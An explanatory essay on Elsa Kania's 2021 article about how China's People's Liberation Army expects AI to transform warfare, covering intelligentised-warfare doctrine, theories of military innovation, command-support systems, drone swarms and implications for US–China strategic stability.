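# Elsa Kania's "Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs" (2021)

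## What does the article ask, and how does it try to answer?

Elsa B. Kania's *Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs*, published online by the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on 12 May 2021, examines how the Chinese military expects artificial intelligence (AI) to change war. Kania argues that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, wants to overtake the US military, not just match it, and hopes to do so by seizing the initiative in a revolution in warfare that is already under way. She traces how Chinese strategists came to this view and uses China's case to test the main theories of why armed forces innovate.

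Chinese officers have a stock phrase for the ambition, 弯道超车, which Kania translates as "turn sharply to surpass". She explains that it describes two cars racing towards a corner, where one takes the inside track and passes the other. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of China's high command, applied the phrase to military AI in October 2017. The image implies that the side with more aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and combat experience keeps its lead until the technology of war changes and part of that lead loses its value.

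Kania had already given a reason to take the idea seriously in an essay for The Strategy Bridge, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017). She wrote that the United States had no real rival in the technologies behind its last great military advance, whereas China and the United States both have a claim to the lead in AI. In the notes to her 2021 article, she also cites the opposing case, a 2019 article by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli on why imitation, reverse engineering and cyber espionage had not let China catch up. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), writing for the RAND Corporation, still list matching or exceeding American capabilities by mid-century as the PLA's most ambitious goal.

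In 2021 Kania was a doctoral candidate in government at Harvard and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She had studied in Beijing and worked from Chinese sources, according to the biography in Andrew Erickson's *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021). Her best-known earlier study, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), surveyed China's plans for military AI. Her later paper *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) dealt with hardware and found that China's advances in "intelligentised" weapons had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. The 2021 article examines the thinking behind these weapons.

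### The military background

The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. Xi began a large reorganisation in late 2015. Until then, the PLA had kept a structure that Soviet advisers helped shape in the 1950s, with four powerful "general departments" in charge of operations, political work, logistics and equipment. In 2016 the reform replaced these departments with an enlarged Central Military Commission (Finkelstein, 2019), which includes Liu Guozhi's Science and Technology Commission. Analysts disagree about how good a fighting force the PLA has become. In *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, Tirk (2026) describes views ranging from the belief that the PLA's role as guardian of Party rule holds it back to the belief that it could already take Taiwan against American intervention.

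A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to alter how wars unfold and who wins them. A new weapon alone is not enough. France had plenty of good tanks in 1940 but lost to Germany, which had combined tanks with radio, aircraft and a doctrine of rapid breakthrough. Soviet theorists developed much of the modern idea in the 1970s and 1980s while watching American progress in sensors and precision weapons, and American planners then took it up. Well before AI came into the discussion, Chinese strategists described the RMA as a historic opportunity to shift the balance with the United States.

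PLA writers divide modern war into successive "forms". Mechanised warfare is fought with tanks, ships and aircraft, as in the Second World War. Informatised warfare (信息化) relies on information technology, networks and precision strike, and the standard example is the American campaign against Iraq in 1991. They expect intelligentised warfare (智能化) to come next, with AI as central to it as information technology is to war now. The scheme matters in practice because Chinese military strategy and doctrine are supposed to follow from the leadership's judgement about the current form of war.

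In practice the three forms overlap. In October 2017 Xi was still giving the PLA until 2020 to "basically" complete mechanisation. Under China's Five-Year Plan for 2021–25, the military was to develop mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation together, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report by the Georgetown research centre CSET. CSET adds that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised warfare and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. Kania says more mildly in a note that the term is hard to define precisely and that PLA authors use it inconsistently. The English word is also her choice, since the official translation of China's 2015 defence white paper uses "smart" where she writes "intelligent" or "intelligentised".

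The American counterpart to this was the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon began in 2014. An "offset" is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's advantages elsewhere. The first, in the early Cold War, was nuclear weapons, and the second was stealth, precision strike and battle networks. The third was to come from learning systems, human-machine teams and networked autonomous weapons. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania judged that these American concepts had evidently intensified China's own search for new directions in its military modernisation. Much of the theoretical interest of the Chinese case lies in how China reacted, since an army can copy a rival's plan or look for a way round it.

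### What the evidence consists of

Kania supports the article with 102 notes, which mostly cite publicly available Chinese-language newspapers, military journals, speeches, government plans and textbooks. Most of these sources date from between August 2014, when Xi called on the PLA to advance military innovation, and May 2019. The bibliography also lists two later books, Shi Haiming and Jia Zhenzhen's *Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Future Warfare* (2019) and Wu Mingxi's *Intelligent Wars* (2020). Most of the Chinese evidence was between two and seven years old when the article came out, and all of it predates the chatbot boom that began in late 2022.

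The texts differ considerably in authority. Xi's speeches, his report to the Party Congress of October 2017 and the 2015 defence white paper state the leadership's position. Statements from within the high command rank next, such as Liu Guozhi's remarks or an article on joint command that the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department published in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* in August 2016. The texts also include officers' textbooks, the best known of which are titled *The Science of Military Strategy*. Many analysts treat the 2013 edition as the most authoritative, but Kania argues that the National Defence University's 2015 version and its 2017 revision deserve more attention. She notes that such a quick revision was unusual, since the university's previous edition dated from 1999.

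Kania's largest single source is the *PLA Daily*, which eighteen of the notes cite by name. The newspaper is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, and nothing appears in it without institutional authorisation, as a researcher who studied its contents explains in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine. Its articles can therefore show which positions the institution has repeatedly allowed into print, though not what officers privately think. But a position can be published without being adopted as policy. Many of the pieces that Kania cites are signed essays in which officers and academics speculate about future war, and a single essay of this kind is weak evidence of official policy.

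One important source for Kania is a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, on how AI would change the rules of the game. She warns that she does not regard it as official or "entirely authoritative", but uses it because similar sentiments recur in other texts of reasonable standing. Her method relies heavily on such recurrence. This is a sensible test, although authors who write for the same few outlets and take their cue from the same speeches are not independent sources. She also acknowledges that some Chinese military authors are more sceptical and that disagreement within the PLA probably continues. On two points of detail, she offers further information on request instead of a citation, so the reader has no source to check.

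### The theories Kania tests

Why would the PLA remake itself for a kind of war that nobody has yet seen? Like other armed forces, it is a large hierarchy with settled careers and habits, and it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Scholars of military innovation have given several answers. *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, a review in Small Wars Journal, describes four main schools, and Kania draws on a somewhat wider set of theories.

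The simplest answer is imitation. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of structural realism in international relations, argued in 1979 that states under threat copy the practices of the most successful power because those that don't fall behind. João Resende-Santos applied the idea to South American states that modelled their armies on European ones between 1870 and 1930. *Technology and Military Diffusion*, a survey for E-International Relations, adds the usual qualification that success depends on having enough resources. On this theory China should copy the United States, and there are signs that it has. PLA authors discuss whether humans should be "in", "on" or "out of" the loop of a weapon's decisions, and Kania observes that they took these terms from American debates.

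Imitation explains the PLA's aim of overtaking the United States less well, because a military that only copies another stays behind it. Kania notes that the PLA does not describe its effort as an "offset", even if it could have that effect. Noon and Bassler, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, were unsure whether China was close to a real RMA or was "merely stumbling along" a path that paralleled American ambitions after the Cold War.

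Barry Posen, in a 1986 study of French, British and German doctrine between the world wars, attributed military innovation to civilian leaders. He argued that soldiers left to themselves prefer what they know, and that politicians force change when they see a growing threat. If the same holds in China, innovation should follow Xi's interventions and quicken as Beijing's fear of the United States grows. Xi's 2014 call for innovation and the reorganisation that followed fit this well. Posen's distinction between civilians and soldiers fits China less well. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's New Military Position* describes civilian control over the Central Military Commission as "very thin", because Xi is its only link to the Party and every other senior member is a military officer. Xi can demand change, but he has no large civilian staff like the Pentagon's to work out what to change.

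That gap leaves room for Stephen Rosen's 1991 theory that peacetime innovation comes from inside the service, when respected senior officers develop a new picture of how to win and then open a path of promotion for younger officers who share it. If the theory fits China, there should be generals with a programme and new careers attached to it. Liu Guozhi is plausibly one such general. On careers, Kania cites a January 2018 report that the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, had picked more than 120 researchers from across the armed forces. That shows the leadership moving talent towards new technology, but testing Rosen's theory would require evidence of whether these researchers rise to command positions, which the report of their recruitment can't provide.

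In his 1996 dissertation on the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines, Owen Cote argued that competition between services for missions and money pushes them to innovate. If this were happening in China, the navy, the air force and the missile force would each promote its own use of AI. Kania cites naval authors on the "intelligent transformation" of maritime operations, but naval authors writing about naval warfare is weak evidence that the navy is competing with other services. Xi's reforms also strengthened central control, which should leave the services less room to compete than their American counterparts have.

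In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz instead asked which states manage to adopt an innovation once it exists. His key concept is "adoption capacity". In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. China has the money. If Horowitz is right, the PLA's success will depend on whether it can find and train the right people and reorganise around them. Several of the Chinese articles that Kania cites discuss such problems, namely the education of a new type of officer and the supply of usable data.

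Dima Adamsky, also in 2010, compared how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to the same information technologies. The Soviets developed the theory before they had the weapons, the Americans built the weapons first, and the Israelis used them in battle with little theory. Adamsky attributed the differences to strategic culture, meaning a military's inherited habits of thought about war. If he is right, China's response to AI should reflect its own strategic culture, whatever the Americans do. The PLA has theorised extensively about a form of war that does not yet exist, which resembles Adamsky's Soviet case.

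In 2011, Dennis Blasko examined a long-running Chinese debate over the maxim that "technology determines tactics". PLA thinkers who accept the maxim should develop new concepts in response to new technology, while those who reject it should first decide how they want to fight and then order the technology to suit. Kania's sources contain traces of both attitudes. Some authors start with AI or 5G and infer the kind of war it must bring, while one 2018 article is about how to develop an operational concept from start to finish.

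In her summary of the article, Kania's firmest claim is that the PLA's approach is likely to differ from parallel American initiatives because of its strategic culture, organisational characteristics and operational requirements. She does not commit to a single theory there. Culture is Adamsky's explanation, and Rosen and Horowitz both emphasise organisation, although they mean different things by it. The operational requirements come from the wars that the PLA expects to fight, above all one near its own coast against an American force that has to cross the Pacific. Together, the three reasons count against pure imitation, since Waltz's logic would make the two militaries more alike over time. The PLA could still borrow heavily, and Kania's evidence of how closely it studies the United States suggests that it borrows selectively.

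It is harder to say how large the difference will be. In another article in War on the Rocks, the author finds that American planners tend to ask how AI can help them strike targets, while Chinese strategists tend to stress paralysing an opponent's information systems. If that is right, the two militaries could buy similar technology and still fight quite differently with it.

### The answer in Kania's dissertation

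Kania later proposed her own theory in her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*. It examines command, meaning how the PLA has organised, equipped and trained itself over its modern history to make decisions in war. Kania argues that the Party's system can, within limits, allow commanders real initiative, and that the record is more mixed than many scholars and American military observers expected. They had thought an army under Party control would stay centralised and inflexible. She finds the extent of the change puzzling because it came without the lessons or immediate pressure of a war, and despite the bureaucratic resistance that most theories predict.

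Kania's explanation is what she calls ideation, the forming of ideas about technology in future war. Senior leaders first set general priorities. Networks of strategists, officers and scientists then turn these into concepts, drawing on trends in technology, studies of foreign militaries and what Kania describes as the PLA's "uniquely scientific outlook on warfare". As the concepts spread and gain acceptance among the experts, they shape changes in structures, equipment and training. She tests the theory in five case studies, on command concepts, command structures, political work, technical systems and the education of commanders. In each, she uses process tracing, which follows a decision step by step to identify what caused it.

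Kania's dissertation goes further than the article by ranking the rival explanations. She considers strategic culture, civil-military relations, organisational theories and emulation, and argues that ideation explains the full extent of the change better than any of them. She gives strategic culture less weight here than in 2021, when it came first among her reasons for expecting China to differ from the United States. The two judgements are compatible, because a stable culture can explain differences between two armies but is poorly suited to explaining change within one.

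The 2021 article's sources already show the kind of sequence the theory requires, since experts filled in the content of Xi's general call for innovation well before he endorsed it. Xi asked for military innovation in general terms in August 2014. In January 2016 a *PLA Daily* author announced the start of an "intelligentisation military revolution". That March the computer program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and by early April the journal *China Military Science* had published the results of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. China's national plan for AI followed in July 2017, and in October Xi called for faster military intelligentisation in his report to the Party Congress.

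The same dates fit the theory of imitation almost as well, because Washington launched the Third Offset in 2014 and PLA authors were reading about it. Ideation is also broad enough to include both leaders' guidance, which is Posen's cause, and the study of foreign armies, which is Waltz's, so much of the evidence that might otherwise support rival theories is also consistent with it. Kania's strongest support would come from cases in which Chinese experts arrived at a concept that had no American model and the PLA then reorganised itself around it. She argues that her theory should hold for other fields of Chinese innovation, and her penultimate chapter takes up AI. But that chapter describes a debate still going on among Chinese officers and scientists, and the changes in the force that would test the theory had not yet happened.

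## What does the PLA mean by intelligentised warfare, and what does it hope to gain?

PLA authors expect AI to spread through the whole force in an intelligentised war, from weapons and intelligence analysis to training and, above all, command. Kania offers her comparison with information technology as the simplest possible definition, and says in a note that she is open to other interpretations. The looseness she warns about comes partly from the Chinese word, 智能化. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) points out that it names a process and also describes any system with AI in it, whether an autonomous drone or a "smart" device. A missile that a Chinese announcement calls "intelligentised" may therefore use a lot of AI or very little.

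### How the idea took hold

The defence white paper of May 2015 contained only the beginnings of the idea. It listed "smart" weapons, along with long-range, precise, stealthy and unmanned ones, as signs that the global revolution in military affairs was entering a new stage, but it still told the PLA to prepare for informatised rather than intelligentised war. In December 2015 the *People's Daily* reported that Liu Zhong of the National University of Defence Technology was already working on an "external brain" for command and control.

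AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol followed in March 2016. Kania writes that the PLA usually learns from foreign wars, but this match deeply shaped its thinking about AI and set off high-level seminars, including the workshop on military command. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so strong players rely on judgement, which armies also want from a commander.

Influential PLA strategists concluded that AI could play an integral part in wartime decisions. Kania quotes one Chinese commentator who likened the Go board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A commander works from partial and sometimes false reports about an enemy who is trying to deceive him, and has few comparable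 wars to learn from.

That August, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department wrote that AI had "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. It wanted AI, big data and cloud computing built into the PLA's new joint command system.

The national AI plan of July 2017 was mainly economic. The government aimed to make China the world's "premier" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The plan also included military uses of AI in command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", a term that Kania takes to cover planning, war-gaming and simulation. At the Party Congress in October, Xi called for faster military intelligentisation and linked it to joint operations based on networked information systems, but he did not say what an intelligentised force would look like.

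### An argument about speed

Much of the theory rests on the claim that the side that decides and acts faster has an advantage. PLA authors often cite the American air force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Informatisation greatly improved observation, but it also produced more data than commanders could use, which Kania describes as a "bottleneck". AI is supposed to clear it by combining reports from many sensors, picking out likely targets and comparing possible responses. Noon and Bassler found similar hopes in Chinese writing on "battlefield perception systems", which would turn targeting data into sets of targets for commanders.

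If faster and better decisions win battles, the side with better software has what PLA authors call an "algorithmic advantage". They also write of "intelligence dominance" (制智权), a term modelled on command of the air and command of the sea. It means using one's own AI freely while preventing the enemy from using theirs. The enemy's data and algorithms then become targets. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) found attacks on both among the themes of Chinese writing.

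The same argument raises the question of what role people would keep. A weapon with a human "in the loop" waits for someone to approve each attack. One with a human "on the loop" acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it, and one with humans "out of the loop" runs without anyone intervening. Chen Hanghui, the army college author whose March 2016 article Kania uses with caution, expected combat to approach a "singularity" (奇点), the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up. Commanders would then have to move from "in" to "on" the loop. They would keep final authority but take no part in individual decisions, and machines would do most of the fighting. It is unclear how much control that authority would give them, since a supervisor who cannot follow events will struggle to know when to step in.

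Other Chinese authors put more weight on cooperation between people and machines. Liu Guozhi expected a hybrid of human and machine intelligence to be the highest form of future intelligence. NIDS (2022), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, likewise found that PLA theorists expect people and machines to routinely make decisions together. Zhang Fengpo argued in a November 2017 commentary that military AI should emphasise the human role. But Kania observes that PLA authors use the terms "coordination", "fusion" and "hybrid" intelligence without clearly defining them, and that they seem to have adapted these ideas mainly from American writing.

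Kania thought the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking humans out of the loop, because PLA authors discussed the possibility openly and said relatively little about law and ethics. But she also noted that PLA leaders tend to keep authority at the top, and that senior officers sometimes use modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves, a practice known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Leaders who distrust their subordinates might welcome machines that follow orders, or they might be just as unwilling to delegate to a machine. Kania concluded that the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon.

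### An example: advising a submarine commander

A Chinese project for nuclear submarines illustrates what AI support for a commander would involve. An unnamed senior scientist described it in early 2018 to the South China Morning Post for the article *China's plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*. The system would draw on its daily interactions with the crew, the submarine's sensors and the navy's growing observation networks.

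If the sonar picked up a faint sound, the system would first estimate how reliable the reading was, because temperature and salinity bend sound in water. A neural network, which learns patterns from examples, would then assess whether the sound came from an enemy vessel and flag the threat. The system would compare the risks and benefits of possible manoeuvres, such as closing in, going quiet or withdrawing, and might suggest one that the captain had not considered. The captain would decide and the crew would carry out the order. The scientist said the navy had no plan to cut crews and wanted "a human hand on every critical post".

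Such a system might misclassify a vessel unlike any in its training data, or an enemy might feed it a misleading sound. The software also has to fit on a small, rugged computer, which the scientist compared to "putting an elephant into a shoebox". Human oversight can also fail, because the system is meant to help officers whose judgement suffers after months under water, and a tired captain may simply accept its recommendations.

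Chinese scientists disagreed about the danger. Zhu Min, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that a system left to learn without restraint could produce a "runaway submarine" with enough nuclear weapons to destroy a continent. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, replied that the crew could switch to manual control at any time, as in a self-driving car. That could help if the machine visibly misbehaved, but a captain who didn't know its advice was wrong would have no reason to take over.

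Kania made a similar point about the project, writing that human involvement was the most practical choice for now but did not guarantee safety. In another essay that year, *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) described how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged a 1983 warning of an American missile attack to be false. An officer who simply trusted the system might have helped to start a nuclear war.

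A joint command post would use AI in much the same way, but for whole campaigns. PLA authors closely studied Deep Green, a 2000s project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its software was meant to generate possible courses of action, predict how each would turn out and update the forecast as the battle developed. A joint commander would choose between plans for many units, and an early error about the enemy's position could distort all of them. Chinese authors remained cautious years later. In articles described by NDU Press (2025), they expected current AI to help draft, simulate and improve plans, but not to replace people.

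### Why a latecomer might like the idea

During the last revolution in military affairs, the PLA fell behind in the information technology that the US military used effectively. Kania reports that the PLA now fears another "generational gap", and even a "technological surprise attack". Liu Guozhi warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He also saw an opportunity, which he compared to overtaking on the bend. The PLA could put its money into new kinds of forces, while the United States still had to maintain and defend its older ones.

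Drone swarms, which are large groups of small aircraft that coordinate among themselves, show the appeal most clearly. Each aircraft is cheap, and losing a few does little harm, while the defender may spend far more shooting them down than the attacker spent building them. Kania suggested that the PLA might use swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. China's Military Museum displayed this scene, with one group of drones scouting, another jamming and a third attacking the carrier.

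The carrier scenario continues the PLA's practice, dating from the 1990s, of developing "trump card" weapons (杀手锏) to attack weak points in American networks. Kania thought AI could take this approach further, because China was no longer a weak power looking for vulnerabilities and could compete to shape the next form of warfare.

The PLA also hoped that AI might make up for its lack of combat experience. Officers who have never fought a war can practise in simulations against an enemy controlled by software. The PLA already relied heavily on computerised war games, and Kania reports that it saw virtual reality as a possible way to make its training more realistic.

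Liu's image of cars on a bend has two weaknesses, however. First, the United States can also benefit from the shift to AI, and it had already announced its own plans for military AI. Second, the PLA can't easily skip the previous stage. Major General Wang Kebin, who had headed the PLA's informatisation department, described intelligentisation as the third step of the information revolution, after digitising equipment and connecting it in networks. A military with poor networks will have less data for its AI.

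### Projects and institutions

The swarms also show how far Chinese demonstrations were from usable weapons. In November 2016 the state-owned electronics company CETC and its partners flew 67 small fixed-wing drones as a coordinated swarm. In June 2017 CETC flew 119, which took off by catapult and performed complex formations. A private company had flown 1,000 drones at an air show in Guangzhou that spring, but Kania could not tell how sophisticated the display was or whether it had any link to the military. These flights were evidence that Chinese engineers could coordinate many aircraft, but not that a swarm could find a target while an enemy jammed its communications and shot at it. Media reports of a CETC demonstration included a computer-animated attack on a missile launcher.

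In September 2017 an AI program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 also beat human teams 7 to 1 at a war game, in a national competition at the PLA's National Defence University. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a professor there, led the PLA's work on computerised war games and was looking into an AI opponent for officers to train against. The program's win was impressive, but the game had fixed rules and a clear score, so the win raises the same doubts as AlphaGo's.

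Target recognition was at the research stage, with the PLA funding projects to identify targets automatically with machine learning and to combine data from different sensors. Engineers at CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, said that future cruise missiles would have a "very high level" of AI and automation, but Kania found too little technical detail to check this. Kania's 2020 paper still referred to weapons "described or advertised" as autonomous.

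The technology that the PLA had already fielded fell far short of the machine-speed war that Chen Hanghui described. The navy flew a drone, the ASN-216, that could take off, land and film by itself. One of the PLA's regional commands had used machine translation, and its armaments department had used a commercial video system to record and analyse training exercises. Kania thought that the army might also have fielded a few unmanned combat vehicles, at least experimentally. Hsieh Yu-lin, writing in a Taiwanese air force journal in October 2020, judged that the PLA was still at an early stage of observing, exploring and testing. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, found that outsiders still could not accurately measure how far PLA forces had adopted AI.

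The institutional changes were easier to verify. The Academy of Military Science, long the PLA's centre for strategy and doctrine, gained a new institute for defence technology, which brought engineers into the same organisation as the theorists. The Science and Technology Commission under Liu Guozhi took on the job of guiding long-term research and helping bring civilian technology into the armed forces, a role Kania compares loosely to DARPA's.

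The policy behind this second task is military-civil fusion, under which China's civilian economy and its military are meant to share technology, people and facilities. In early 2017 Xi took charge of a new Party commission to direct it. The policy matters for AI because private companies led much of the research. One of them, iFlytek, had received a licence to supply the military in 2014 and was working with the PLA on speech recognition, which could help with intelligence work. People could also work in both sectors. Li Deyi, for example, was a PLA major general who also chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and developed self-driving cars.

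### Obstacles and doubts

Military-civil fusion often worked badly in practice. The PLA preferred to buy from state defence companies, and private firms struggled to meet its standards. Liu Guozhi himself warned of duplicated work and a lack of common standards. Kania added that Chinese companies might not always be eager to work with the military.

Kania also expected the PLA to struggle to collect, manage and share the data it needs on its own forces and likely opponents. Chinese planners expected the country to hold 30 per cent of the world's data by 2030, but shopping records and street-camera footage are of little use for recognising an American submarine. The PLA's services and departments also tended to keep their data in separate systems.

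The PLA was also short of skilled people. Kania cites LinkedIn figures from early 2017 showing 850,000 AI workers in the United States and 50,000 in China. The real gap was probably smaller, because LinkedIn was much less popular in China, but the Chinese government acknowledged a severe shortage. Kania adds that the PLA might see AI as a way to manage with less capable personnel, although advanced systems often need more highly trained ones.

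Because the PLA is loyal to the Party, it may hesitate to rely on software that its political officers can't fully control. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party; one called it "corrupt and incompetent". Kania also warned that complex AI systems were almost certain to make mistakes, and that the PLA might not yet recognise how many new problems automation can create.

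Some Chinese authors also had doubts. Kania found warnings in PLA writing that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should apply it selectively, according to real operational needs. Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, raised a more basic challenge in a Peking University journal in 2020. They described current AI as a tool for processing data according to clear rules. They expected it to make individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, to allow looser and more resilient networks of forces, and to speed up the OODA loop. But they thought the result would still be informatised war, fought with more intelligent units.

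The disagreement is partly about labels, since Jia and Wang accepted many of the effects that PLA theorists predicted. But it matters for Liu Guozhi's hopes, because if AI mainly improves existing networked forces, the US military stands to gain the most, as it had the best networks and the most experience using them in 2020.

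## What does the article imply for US–China competition and strategic stability?

Although the PLA does not call its policy an offset, Kania thinks AI could make up for advantages that the United States has built over decades. Kania wrote in a 2017 Strategy Bridge essay on "trump cards" and leapfrogging, *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*, that China was trying to lead in fields where older American technology might not give "a decisive edge".

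The Chinese navy's inexperience in flying crewed aircraft from carriers might even help it adopt drones. Kania's Hoover Institution essay discusses the CH-7, a stealth drone that China revealed at the Zhuhai air show in 2018. The drone prompted speculation that the navy might be the first to bring drones into regular service on carriers. Kania also saw less of the attachment to human pilots that seems to slow other militaries down.

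Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that catching up is much harder for latecomers than it used to be. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China has struggled to bring its fighter jets up to American standards. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an exponential rise in the complexity of weapons. Andrea Gilli told The Diplomat in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019) that imitators now need a far more advanced industrial, scientific and technological base. Kania partly agrees. She wrote in her 2020 paper on AI weapons that cyber theft and industrial espionage had sped up China's military modernisation, but that shortages of skilled workers and engineering experience remained.

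AI software spreads more easily than jet engine designs, since leading companies have published their results and given away important tools. But a working weapon also needs sensors, chips, secure networks and extensive testing, and Gilli and Gilli's argument applies fully to these. Easy copying would not necessarily favour China. If the PLA can quickly adopt American methods, the US military can adopt Chinese ones, and neither will keep a lead for long.

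A latecomer can therefore leap ahead only if the new technology reduces the value of the leader's older forces more than it improves them. The latecomer also needs its own supply of data, chips and skilled people, and it has to learn to fight with the technology before the leader adapts. Around 2020, it looked doubtful that China had such a supply. CSET studied 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics had published between 2016 and 2020. It found the shortages of data and skilled people that Kania had expected, and also that the PLA lacked high-end chips and had too few personnel with the right security clearances.

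Kania told Gady in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (2020), an interview for The Diplomat, that the US military still appeared to be the leader, but that it was "far too soon to call" the competition. She thought countries might lead in different areas, such as the United States in cyber operations and China in autonomous hypersonic weapons. In that case, the PLA might gain an advantage in a war near China's coast without overtaking the US military as a whole.

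Chinese specialists were also less confident in their writing than Xi was in his speeches. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, found that they focused on catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it. Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA's war-gaming expert, warned in 2016 that a military that fell behind in intelligentisation might never recover, because war might come before it could. Xi's ambition and Hu's fear both lead to more spending on military AI, so a foreign observer may find it hard to tell which of them led to a new weapon.

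### How AI could make the rivalry less stable

This is the core of a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. American officials launched the Third Offset Strategy partly because they worried about Chinese and Russian progress. Chinese analysts then called the strategy destabilising, according to the Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies*. A scholar at the PLA's Academy of Military Science said the United States was arming against an "imaginary enemy" and making a military crisis more likely.

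Kania argues that AI makes the security dilemma worse because outsiders can't easily observe improvements. A satellite can photograph a new aircraft carrier, but a missile with better target-recognition software looks the same as before. When CETC flew 200 drones together in May 2018, observers could count them but could not tell how autonomous they were. Each side may therefore overestimate the other and invest more to keep up.

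Overestimation is the best-supported part of this argument. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overrate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their fears to the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The experts often cited America's lead as a reason to invest more. But CSET could compare their estimates only with public reporting, and secret American programmes might justify some of their concern. Engineers who want funding also have a reason to exaggerate a rival's lead.

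There is less evidence that these beliefs change policy. *The US Factor* describes a widespread belief in Washington that China had already won the AI race, and argues that such talk helped motivate American restrictions on chip exports. If so, perception clearly led to action, although a government that wanted to preserve its lead could have imposed the same restrictions. Uncertainty can also make a state complacent. Kania says she began her research because she thought American officials were underestimating China.

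Software can also contribute to a war without controlling a weapon. If an image-analysis program mistook an exercise for preparations to attack, leaders might put their forces on alert, and the other side might see the alert and do the same. Kania warns that AI makes mistakes "no human would make", especially when it moves from simulated training to real conditions. The technical evidence for such mistakes is strong, since small changes to an image can make a program misidentify what it shows. The rest of the sequence is conjecture, because officers would have to miss the error and leaders would have to act on it before other intelligence corrected them.

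Autonomous systems could also interact in ways that neither side planned. If one side's drone boat were programmed to follow any vessel that enters an area, and the other side's to treat close pursuit as an attack, both could work as designed and still start a fight. Testing would probably not reveal the problem, because neither military will show the other its software. A partial precedent is the stock market crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. There is no comparable evidence from encounters between rival militaries, so this step of Kania's argument is plausible but largely untested.

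The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. China has traditionally relied on "assured retaliation", keeping a fairly small arsenal that could survive a first strike and hit back. Kania told Gady that better sensors, data processing and AI might make such an arsenal easier to find and destroy. But an attacker would need to be extremely reliable. If China had 100 mobile launchers and each attack on one had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, five launchers would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be below 1 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, that chance rises to about 37 per cent. So small improvements in tracking could matter a great deal, but only for an attacker that could already track launchers very well.

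Kania also suggests that AI could help stability. If it improved China's early warning, Chinese leaders might be more confident that they could respond to a nuclear attack in time, and so feel less pressure to act early in a crisis. This is also conjecture, and the effect depends on how they use the extra time. They could check whether the warning was real, or they could adopt plans to launch before enemy missiles arrived, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

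### Chinese views of the danger

Many Chinese experts share these concerns. The specialists in CSET's sample generally believed that AI would undermine strategic stability, most often because it could cause miscalculation or escalation and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems to cyberattack or leave it less time to respond. One concern was the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that uses AI. The articles in the sample show what people close to the technology were writing, but they are not statements of government policy.

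The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian examined the problem more systematically in a 2021 article on "smart" warfare and stability between the United States and China. He argues that military AI can be dangerous whether it works well or badly.

Qi's argument about AI that works well draws on game theory. Two rivals can cooperate without trusting each other if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because cheating would bring punishment later. Nuclear deterrence works in a similar way, since a state that strikes first must expect retaliation. Qi thinks that faster and more precise weapons could weaken this restraint by making a single decisive blow seem possible. He adds that a country need not have such weapons to upset the balance, as long as its rival believes it does. Leaders who fear losing their nuclear weapons may act even if the fear is mistaken, which makes the nuclear danger more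 serious than the number of launchers alone would suggest.

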